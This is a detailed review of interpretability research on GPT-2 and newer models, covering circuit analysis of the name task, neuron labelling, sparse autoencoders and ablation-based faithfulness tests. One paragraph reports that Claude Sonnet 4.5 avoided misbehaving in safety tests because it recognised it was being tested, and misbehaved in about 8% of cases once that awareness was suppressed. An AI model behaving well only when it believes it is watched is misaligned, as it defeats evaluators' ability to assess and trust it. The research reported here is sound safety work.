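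Gould and colleagues studied a head in the larger model Pythia-1.4B to find out how one matrix can advance both days and numbers. The vector for "February" is roughly a sum of two vectors, one for "second in its list" and one for "month". Two learned linear maps could separate these vectors, which could then be recombined. The researchers combined the position from a Roman numeral, a type of input the maps had not seen in training, with the list from "January". The result decoded to the right month except for I, V and X, which are also letters. The head relies mostly on a number's last digit. A sparse autoencoder found features shared by numbers with the same last digit, and applying the head to the feature for 2 raised the scores of numbers ending in 3. A probe trained only on numerals could read the corresponding digit from days, months and other lists in 94 of 102 cases.

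This evidence explains much about how the Pythia head works but less about what a successor head mostly does. The score is based on a chosen list of tokens that have successors, so even a perfect score would not show what the head does with other tokens. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads matter in ordinary text that involves counting, such as numbered lists, but also that they do other jobs, including work on acronyms. They give no figure equivalent to McDougall and colleagues' 76.9%.

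### Naming the neurons of the last layer

In the notation of *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), an MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Each neuron's input weights are a row of W_in, and its output weights are the matching column of W_out. The function σ, called GELU, leaves positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. A label can describe what a neuron responds to or what it adds to the output, and these descriptions may differ.

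Balogh tried to label each neuron in GPT-2's last MLP, in layer 11. Using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, he named 27 of the 3,072 neurons and left about 3,040 as "entangled". Seven of the 27, the consensus neurons, are active on most tokens, and Balogh associates each with an aspect of normal text, such as the continuation of a clause or a mention of dates and names. He calls the other 20 an exception handler. One of them, neuron 2123, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, typically where the text is hard to predict. On those tokens, the 20 neurons fall into three groups. The table shows how much of the MLP's output each group supplies on those tokens, and how perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) changes when Balogh sets the group to zero on all text.

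| Group | Neurons | Main effect or trigger | Share of output size | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Raise common words such as "the" and "in" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Lower wrong candidates, mend split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
| All 20 | 20 | | | +2.1% |

The neurons with the largest output are not the ones that matter most. Neuron 2123 matters even less by itself: removing it changes perplexity by under 0.1%, though it is the best sign that the exception handler is active. Balogh presents the scheme as pseudocode with an "if" statement that depends on this neuron, but says the neuron is a readout and not a cause. The pseudocode therefore describes which neurons are active together, not a program that GPT-2 runs.

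Balogh also counted how many of the seven consensus neurons were active and measured how much the MLP changed the probability of the correct next token. The MLP raised it by an average of 19 percentage points when none were active and 1.4 points when four were, but lowered it by 2 points when all seven were. He concludes that the MLP makes predictions worse on predictable text and can't leave the prediction unchanged.

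That conclusion depends on measuring average probability. Training optimizes log probability, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, so a slightly less confident model can score worse on Balogh's measure but better on log probability. Even with all seven neurons active, the MLP moved 7,674 right answers into first place and only 3,530 out of it.

Some neurons that are nearly always active may just supply a roughly constant correction. *VISIT* (2023) suggested this for neurons it found in each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium, the next size up. Balogh argues that his groups exist only in GPT-2's final layer, because the five core neurons there are active at almost exactly the same times (an overlap of up to 0.998, where 1 is perfect), while no other layer exceeded 0.384. But the automatic search he used on the other layers scored just 0.123 on the final layer (layer 11)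 and missed the groups he already knew about, so it could have missed similar groups elsewhere.

Balogh's results are more convincing as evidence against an older label, "knowledge neurons". Earlier work on BERT, a different kind of language model, had used it for neurons that seemed to store facts such as the capital of France. Balogh applied the same method to layer 11 of GPT-2 with 20 factual prompts. Many of the same neurons came up whatever the fact, and on average 7 of the top 20 were among his 27. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas removing a stored fact should have lowered it. The method picks out neurons that strongly influence the answer, and in this layer the influence is mostly negative. The facts may still be stored in earlier MLPs, which he did not test.

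### Learned features and what they lose

The usual explanation for the 3,040 entangled neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons and so spreads each property over several. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes the feature strengths fᵢ and a reconstruction x̂:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

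x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction that feature i reads and vᵢ the direction it writes. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, so the two conflict. Suppose the activation x consists of one feature with strength a, so that x = a·v, where v has length 1. The best strength f then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore makes every active feature too weak and removes the faint ones. Setting λ to zero would remove this error, but the autoencoder could then pass the activation through unchanged and explain nothing. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on Stanford University's website, makes this point and a more serious one, that more than one set of features can fit the same activations even with no error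 and a fixed number of active features. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are the ones GPT-2 uses.

A transcoder has nearly the same design as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains one with the same kind of penalty. Autoencoders on either side of an MLP leave the MLP itself unexplained. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so a researcher can follow how one feature leads to another.

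A full replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of the MLP's, so the transcoder's errors pass on to later layers. A local replacement model, the kind Goodfire used for the later-year task, adds the error back on each prompt, which leaves an unexplained term in every layer. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features, summarises several such replications, including the one on GPT-2, as producing generally sensible graphs with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces.

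Attention is harder to replace, because it moves information between positions. In November 2026 nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described an attempt to substitute transcoders for all of GPT-2's components, using one design for the MLPs, one for the values that heads copy, and one for queries and keys. The query-key version learns separate features for the current token and the earlier one, with about 10 to 20 of each active at a time. It rebuilds each head's query q̂ and key k̂ from them and computes the attention score as

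q̂ · k̂ / 8

where 8 is the square root of the 64 numbers in each vector. Multiplying this out turns the score into a sum over pairs, each made of one query feature and one key feature, plus some constant terms. With 10 to 20 features on each side there are 100 to 400 pairs, and each is in principle a statement such as "a position expecting a name attends to a name". That would explain why a head attends where it does, which transcoders for MLPs leave out. It is also a demanding test, since each of the 12 layers works from the errors of the ones before. A similar approach already exists for a newer model: Neuronpedia offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which learned units replace the attention heads as well as the MLPs.

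### Whether the description can become complete

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach, and that the results useful for safety had come from very partial understanding. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how well they balanced accurate reconstruction against sparsity. In hindsight, it could not say what a given reconstruction error meant or how small the error had to be. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

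The team's preferred example comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted one direction in activation space that represented being tested, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They did not need to explain the rest of the network. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same example to argue for tying research to tasks that can show whether it works. The team does not say that ambitious work should stop, or that it can't succeed with more time. One reader replied that people who make major scientific advances can rarely say beforehand what those advances will be useful for.

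*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is much more hopeful. It argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are legible without an autoencoder. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the design, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these have one main role, 7% have two related ones and 2–4% remain unexplained. Responses that seem unrelated often belong to a single role that grew by small steps. For example, one neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy",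 and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes, as Cammarata says. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, provides firmer tests. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so weak activations may not matter much. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible simulation could.

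Some neurons may seem incoherent only because researchers label them by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases (the tool is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

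All of this evidence comes from networks other than GPT-2. Cammarata's covers InceptionV1, Qwen3-32B and models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and he credits part of the improvement to newer designs, which GPT-2 lacks. Each neuron in Qwen and Llama also multiplies two inputs together, while a GPT-2 neuron has only one. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started studied GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and found only about 1.7% of its neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Better tools might raise that figure considerably. Balogh's 27 neurons out of 3,072 don't settle how many can be interpreted either, since "entangled" means only that his method produced no label.

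Even good labels for every unit would not amount to a readable program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that all features must interact through the narrow residual stream, so the weights link many unrelated pairs. Some of these links are large enough to suggest a function, although the features never occur together in real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the links between features went unused across millions of tokens.

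## Testing whether the circuit accounts for the behaviour

A circuit can leave out much of what GPT-2 does on a task even if every component is labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their 26 heads together, using three criteria that later studies build on.

### Three criteria

To score a circuit C, Wang and colleagues replace the output of every attention head outside C with its average over prompts that contain three different names, then run the rest of GPT-2 as usual. F(C) is the resulting average logit difference, and F(M) is the full model's. They do not replace the MLPs' outputs, so every circuit they test runs with all 12 MLPs intact.

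Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

A circuit can have a small gap and still be only part of the explanation. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure a gap of zero, but will have missed half of the mechanism and will wrongly predict that the model fails if C₁ is damaged.

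Completeness is designed to catch this. It removes the same set of parts, K, from the circuit and from the model, and requires the two to stay alike for every K inside C:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

In the example, let K be all of C₁. Removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, so it fails, but the model still gets the answer from C₂, so the gap is now large.

The full model would pass both tests perfectly, so a third criterion has to penalise unnecessary parts. Minimality requires every part v to make a difference. Removing v by itself isn't a fair test, because in a circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂, no single removal changes anything. The researcher may therefore remove another set K first, and v passes if this difference is large for at least one K:

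|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

Choosing K = C₂ shows that a given part of C₁ matters. Failing the completeness test for one K is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete, whereas a part passes the minimality test if it matters for at least one K. Minimality in this sense means only that each part does something under some conditions, so a smaller circuit might still do just as well.

### How the name circuit scored

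The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three heads with less distinct attention patterns. Its average logit difference differed from the full model's by only 0.1.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test completeness on every one. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, then each group of heads, such as all the name movers. They then ran a greedy search that built a subset K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

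| Test | 26 heads | 13 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with nothing removed | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Gap after random removals | Small | Often large |
| Gap after removing a whole group | Small | Often large |
| Largest gaps from the greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The simpler, 13-head circuit is more faithful but looks less complete, probably in part because of the negative name movers. Removing these heads from the larger circuit raised its score to 4.07, well above the full model's. The 13-head circuit lacks them, but it also lacks some heads that raise the score, so the two omissions may partly cancel out.

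The greedy search found serious gaps in both circuits. A gap of 3.09 is 87% of the full model's logit difference, so for some removals the circuit poorly predicts what GPT-2 will do. One of the sets contained two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two heads from the induction step (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous-token head (2.2). Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing in such cases. Only the two easier tests provide evidence that the larger circuit is more complete.

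All 26 heads passed the minimality test, each changing the circuit's score by at least 1% of the full score. Some, such as head 8.10, passed easily. After the other three S-inhibition heads were removed, the circuit scored 1.01 with head 8.10 and 0.24 without it. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed, with a score of 0.45 against 0.41, and only after all the name movers and negative heads were removed.

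The formula also does not account for the direction of the effect, so passing this test does not confirm a head's label. Removing a name mover should lower the score, but with the other two name movers gone, removing head 9.6 raised it from 1.91 to 2.11, and the head still passed.

### The heads that take over

Removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, so Wang and colleagues used path patching on the model without them to find the heads that were now producing the answer. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect of more than 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

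In the undamaged model, these eight backup heads behave differently from one another. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to " Mary" and the first " John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first " John", and 9.7 attends to the second.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. This favours networks that spread important work across several parts. They did not test the idea, for example by looking for backups in a model trained without dropout.

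Later work found similar compensation, known as self-repair, well beyond this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in what the head wrote directly towards it:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

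If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later parts of the model overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for 30% of self-repair, even though no other part of the model takes over the head's function. They also found neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less once the head is removed.

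Normalisation seems to be a smaller factor in GPT-2's name circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) held the normalisation divisors fixed, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers with the backups frozen at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups helps to preserve the answer.

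Gong and colleagues also propose a way to find such heads without knowing them in advance. It measures the effect of removing a head twice, before and after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows:

score(u) = effect of removing u without the name movers − effect of removing u with them

Measurements on the undamaged model can't identify backup heads on their own, because a completely dormant backup would look the same as an irrelevant head. The new ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the eight published backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the undamaged model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, lowered the ranking's score to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

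Choosing backups by the same ranking made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues began with a circuit that had no backups and compared how much it and the full model lost when the name movers were removed. The two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight published backups reduced the difference to 0.30, while adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24. This checks completeness for only one choice of K, the name movers. The sets from the greedy search, which mix heads from several groups, would each need their own ranking.

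### Whether this is repair at all

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later heads oppose the name movers all the time, rather than responding to damage. In their view, removing the name movers only makes this opposition disappear.

A single removal can't distinguish the two explanations, so they varied the size of the intervention. They took pairs of prompts that were identical except that the two names had changed places. If a is an activation of a name mover on one prompt and a′ is the corresponding activation on the other, they set it to

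(a + a′)/2 + (λ/2)(a − a′)

At λ = 1, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have their normal activations. At λ = −1 they have their activations from the other prompt, and at λ = 0 they have the midpoint of the two, which favours neither name. At each setting, the experiment measured how much every later head contributed to the right answer.

A head that waits for a failure should contribute the same amount until the signal becomes weak, and then more. A head that opposes the signal all along should follow a straight line with a negative slope γ:

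contribution = b + γλ

Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven slopes were negative. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those seven heads, though other smooth curves might fit as well.

The evidence is much stronger for head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, than for the rest. Its slope was −0.89, while the other six slopes add up to only −0.36. Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, 10.10 had a small slope, and 10.1 and 10.6 had none that the experiment could reliably detect. The fourth, 9.0, is in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so changing them could not affect it. The result is also somewhat fragile. Without the measurements at λ = 1, two of the heads that the intervention could affect failed the test, and one head that it could not affect passed.

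McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to the right name, which gives some independent support for extending the idea to the backups. Removing the name movers would then end an effect that is always present, and no part of GPT-2 would have to detect a failure. Gong and colleagues also saw the backups' contribution grow gradually as they removed more of the name movers. Their freezing experiment shows that the later change preserves the answer, which is compatible with the change being automatic.

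If other heads can take over when the name movers are removed, GPT-2 does not need the name movers to get the answer right, but they may still produce the answer in the undamaged model. The accurate claim would then be that GPT-2 needs either the name movers or their backups.

If later heads always counteract the name movers, the 5% drop is the difference between two larger effects. Suppose the name movers add 3.0 to the logit difference and a later head subtracts 1.5 in response. Removing the name movers also removes that response, so the score falls by only 1.5. The experiment correctly measures the effect of removing the name movers, but this is only half of what they normally contribute. If normalisation causes part of the effect, that part isn't specific to names and would also occur after removing other components that lengthen the final vector.

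A researcher can separate the direct effect of a removal from the effect of later parts responding to it by measuring the removal twice, once with the later parts frozen and once with them free to change. Measuring only with them free to change can be misleading. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) used patching on 50 prompts to pick the six most important heads for the name task. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 22%, but removing six random heads lowered it by 28.8%.

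### How the score depends on the test

The 87% faithfulness figure depends on the details of the experiment. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with changes that researchers had considered reasonable. The seven earlier studies they compared had each used a different method.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating individual connections instead gave much higher scores. When the ablations also followed the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This test matches their description of the circuit most closely, so the result is a bad sign. It means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every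 token position.

Even the order of two arithmetic steps matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave much higher scores. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
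| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average first, then percentage | 2.25 | 2.25 | 100% |
| Percentage first, then average | | | 187.5% |

The circuit scores 100% even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt. The real circuit has the same problem. The middle half of its scores on individual prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. It also did better on prompts that began with the repeated name, as in "John and Mary … John", than on those in the order of the running example. The circuit therefore explains GPT-2's average preference better than it explains the model's prediction on a particular prompt.

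Miller and colleagues show that the right circuit can itself depend on the method, so these methods can give different circuits without any of them being wrong. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but can leave it out when the activation is swapped for one from another prompt, because the information stays intact.

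Conmy and colleagues had tested search algorithms on this model and found that the algorithms missed parts of the circuit. But their study used one kind of ablation for the search and scored the results against a circuit defined by the other. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. For the name task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should explain why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only why GPT-2 outputs one name rather than another.

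Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, think that one method does have a special claim. Replacing an activation can do harm by deleting information, but also by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the first kind of harm shows how much the part matters. Their optimal ablation replaces the part's output with whichever constant vector does the least damage:

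a* = the vector a that minimises the average of L(GPT-2 with the part set to a, GPT-2)

Here L measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it can't carry information about any particular one. If another replacement that ignores the prompt does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. On the name task, optimal ablation of a typical head or MLP did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation.

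The type of ablation affects how good the published circuit looks. Under the other kinds of ablation, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less error than the published one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because careful manual work ought to have found most of the important parts. But a researcher who accepts that argument can't use the method as independent evidence that the published circuit is good.

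Optimal ablation can also let a circuit pass the test without detecting that a name occurs twice. Li and Janson fit the constants to the task's own prompts, so the constants can carry that information, as averages over those prompts do. *MIB* includes optimal ablation as one option for finding circuits, with a separate constant learned for each part.

### Making a circuit small enough to check

Even after settling on one kind of ablation, researchers can rarely prove that a circuit is strictly minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would account for the behaviour. The proof requires testing every subset of the circuit's connections. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, which is manageable, but automated searches of GPT-2 often return hundreds of connections, and a circuit with 400 has about 10^120 subsets.

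In August 2026, Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, proposed changing the model until its circuit is small enough to check. The method repeats the following steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by estimated importance and cut the weakest 30%.
2. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the model's predictions through the remaining connections match those of the original model.
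3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task is within 5 percentage points of its original level and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar applied this procedure to four behaviours in eight models, including the name task in GPT-2. In 30 of the 32 cases, the circuits were smaller than those from the best search of the unmodified model, by a factor of 8 on average. The same procedure gave larger circuits in 29 cases when the adapter was not trained, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

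Across repeated runs, 19 circuits had 13 connections or fewer, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each. Eleven were exactly minimal. Most of the others had one to three more connections than they needed, though in the worst case 3 of 12 would have been enough. The smaller circuits also made it practical to remove connections in pairs. Every circuit tested this way had pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects, so even in a minimal circuit the connections don't all contribute independently.

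GPT-2's name circuit shrank to 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. A comparable search of the unmodified model kept 61 heads, including 25 of those 26. Each head in the 24-head circuit needs at least one outgoing connection, so the circuit was almost certainly too large for the exhaustive test. It also omitted three of the eight backup heads. The procedure favours small, faithful circuits but does not test for completeness, so it could remove one of two parallel circuits without penalty.

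The main objection is that the proof applies to the retrained model rather than the original, which is the one that needed explaining. Senthil Kumar acknowledges this and reports several checks on how closely the two models match. Across all the behaviours, the condensed circuits typically gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts. A circuit found in the original model usually contained all the connections in the condensed one, so the method seems to concentrate the behaviour in connections that already mattered.

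The agreement in outputs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adapter was trained to produce it. Another test exchanged the internal signals of the S-inhibition heads between prompts. Under the published algorithm, this should switch the answer to the other name. It did in 93% of pairs in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2. The retrained model follows the published algorithm more closely than the original does, so an explanation that fits the retrained model well may still leave out part of how the original GPT-2 chooses the name.

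## Testing the account on the model's mistakes and on new prompts

GPT-2 prefers the wrong name on about one Mary-and-John prompt in a hundred. These errors barely affect an average logit difference, but they are a good test of an explanation. Many procedures give the right name, so a circuit can match GPT-2's successes while working differently inside, but far fewer would go wrong on the same prompts as GPT-2. New kinds of prompt also test an explanation by showing whether it predicts anything beyond the sentences researchers used to build it.

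### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues built 100,000 prompts from 15 templates, with the two names in both orders. GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher on 884 of them. They ran several circuits on these errors and on 10,000 of the correct cases, and counted how often each circuit ranked the same name higher as GPT-2 did. The share of matches is called correct agreement for the cases GPT-2 got right and error agreement for those it got wrong.

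A single score for all prompts would hide how well the circuit reproduces GPT-2's mistakes. A circuit that always predicted the right name would match GPT-2 on 99.1% of the 100,000 prompts but reproduce none of its mistakes. With only two candidate names, a circuit that fails to reproduce a mistake has predicted the right name.

The table shows the results when averages from three-name prompts replace everything outside the circuit. Edge Pruning is a search method that learns an on–off gate for each connection.

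| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, by Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The EAP-IG circuit contains a fifth of GPT-2's connections but fails to reproduce more than half of its errors. All three automated methods were set up to match GPT-2's whole output distribution, including on prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, so their objective did not favour right answers.

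When activations from individual three-name prompts are used instead of averages, the manual circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6%, but its correct agreement falls to 91.2%. Part of the rise in error agreement may therefore come from the circuit making more mistakes in general.

### Whether rarity or close calls explain the gap

The search methods saw only 135 errors among 13,000 prompts, so they may have had too few to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At GPT-2's real error rate, this change would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts but lose about 7,600 matches on correct answers. A search on equal numbers of errors and successes had a similar result (44.2% and 91.4%), so the rarity of errors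 explains some, but not most, of the gap between the two agreement rates.

GPT-2 also tends to make errors by narrow margins. If it only slightly prefers " John", a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer to " Mary". Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with right answers that GPT-2 had chosen by nearly the same margin, within 0.1 logits, and found pairs for 805 of the 884 errors. In these pairs, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors. Small random inaccuracies would have reduced both rates about equally. In some larger models answering science questions, the same pairing removed much or all of the gap, so narrow margins do matter there.

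There may be a simpler explanation: the circuit is biased towards the right name by the same amount on every prompt. Matching the margins doesn't rule this out, because such a bias would preserve the narrow successes and reverse the narrow errors, as in the matched pairs. One can test for it by shifting the circuit's preference towards the repeated name by a constant amount and checking whether GPT-2's errors reappear. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison when they tried to repair the circuit.

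### Putting back what the circuit left out

The published circuit includes each of its 26 heads at one position in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position, for ones that would make the circuit repeat GPT-2's errors. The search rewarded circuits for making the same errors as GPT-2. It penalised larger circuits, and those whose agreement with GPT-2's correct answers fell by more than half a percentage point. It selected 63 additions, which they tested without further changes on 26,000 new prompts, where GPT-2 made 225 errors.

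| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Published circuit with a constant shift | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Published circuit with random additions | 17.3–41.3% | |
| Published circuit with the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

Zhang and colleagues set the constant shift so that it would reduce correct agreement about as much as the 63 additions. The shift recovered few of the errors, so a uniform bias can't be the main problem. The additions must carry information that differs from prompt to prompt. Random additions of the same structure helped somewhat, with a median of 29.3%, as expected when restoring any part brings the circuit closer to the full model.

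The repaired circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but matched 106 fewer of its correct answers. On a separate set of 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the limit used in the search. When the ablation instead used activations from individual prompts as replacements, the repair raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and also improved agreement on correct answers.

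The repaired circuit is a much less tidy explanation. It has 89 head positions instead of 26, it still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and the search doesn't show what the added positions do. Zhang and colleagues worked out part of this by tracing the recovered errors.

### Tracing a wrong answer

One of the errors is on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is " Sara", but GPT-2 prefers " Courtney". The published circuit chooses " Sara", and the repaired one chooses " Courtney". In outline, the repaired circuit reaches the wrong name as follows:

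1. Some of the added heads bring in information from the rest of the sentence, including the object, " bone".
2. This changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second " Courtney". These heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. The name movers' queries change in turn, and they attend more to " Courtney".
4. They copy the name they attend to, so " Courtney" wins.

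The name movers and S-inhibition heads were already in the published circuit. They produce the wrong answer here because they receive an input that the circuit leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues tested these steps on all 137 recovered errors. They inserted the change in what the S-inhibition heads read from the repeated name into the name movers' queries in the published circuit, leaving the keys and values unchanged. The circuit then predicted the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

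To test the role of the object, they changed the information that the added heads collect from the object's position to what it would be if the word there were "snack" and the rest of the prompt were the same. This corrected the model's answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the change but held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, but not all of it. The experiment doesn't show which property of a bone matters.

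Other errors involve the key of the right name. The additions include five heads in layer 0 that act at that name's position. Inserting the repaired circuit's name-mover keys at that position alone reproduced 35 of the errors, while inserting them at any other position reproduced none. Wang and colleagues left these keys out of their analysis, which matters little when GPT-2 is right but omits one source of its mistakes.

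Zhang and colleagues call agreement on errors a necessary but not sufficient test. A circuit could give the same wrong name as GPT-2 for a different reason, and only experiments like these can show whether it does.

### A word that causes failures and a feature that marks them

The object also matters in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the May 2026 audit in which GPT-2 got 79.7% of prompts right. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). For the other seven objects, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 16.2%. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93.3%.

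The audit counted a failure whenever GPT-2's first word was not the right name, even if GPT-2 still ranked the right name above the wrong one. The 93.3% therefore cannot be compared with Zhang and colleagues' error rate of about 0.9%. Some of these failures may also be unrelated to how GPT-2 chooses between two names.

The audit looked for the source of the failures among 24,576 sparse-autoencoder features of the residual stream entering layer 8. Feature 17,491 stood out because it was, on average, about 56 times as strong on failures as on successes. Its automatic label on Neuronpedia refers to cryptographic keys. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 treats door keys as encryption keys, which disrupts its choice of name.

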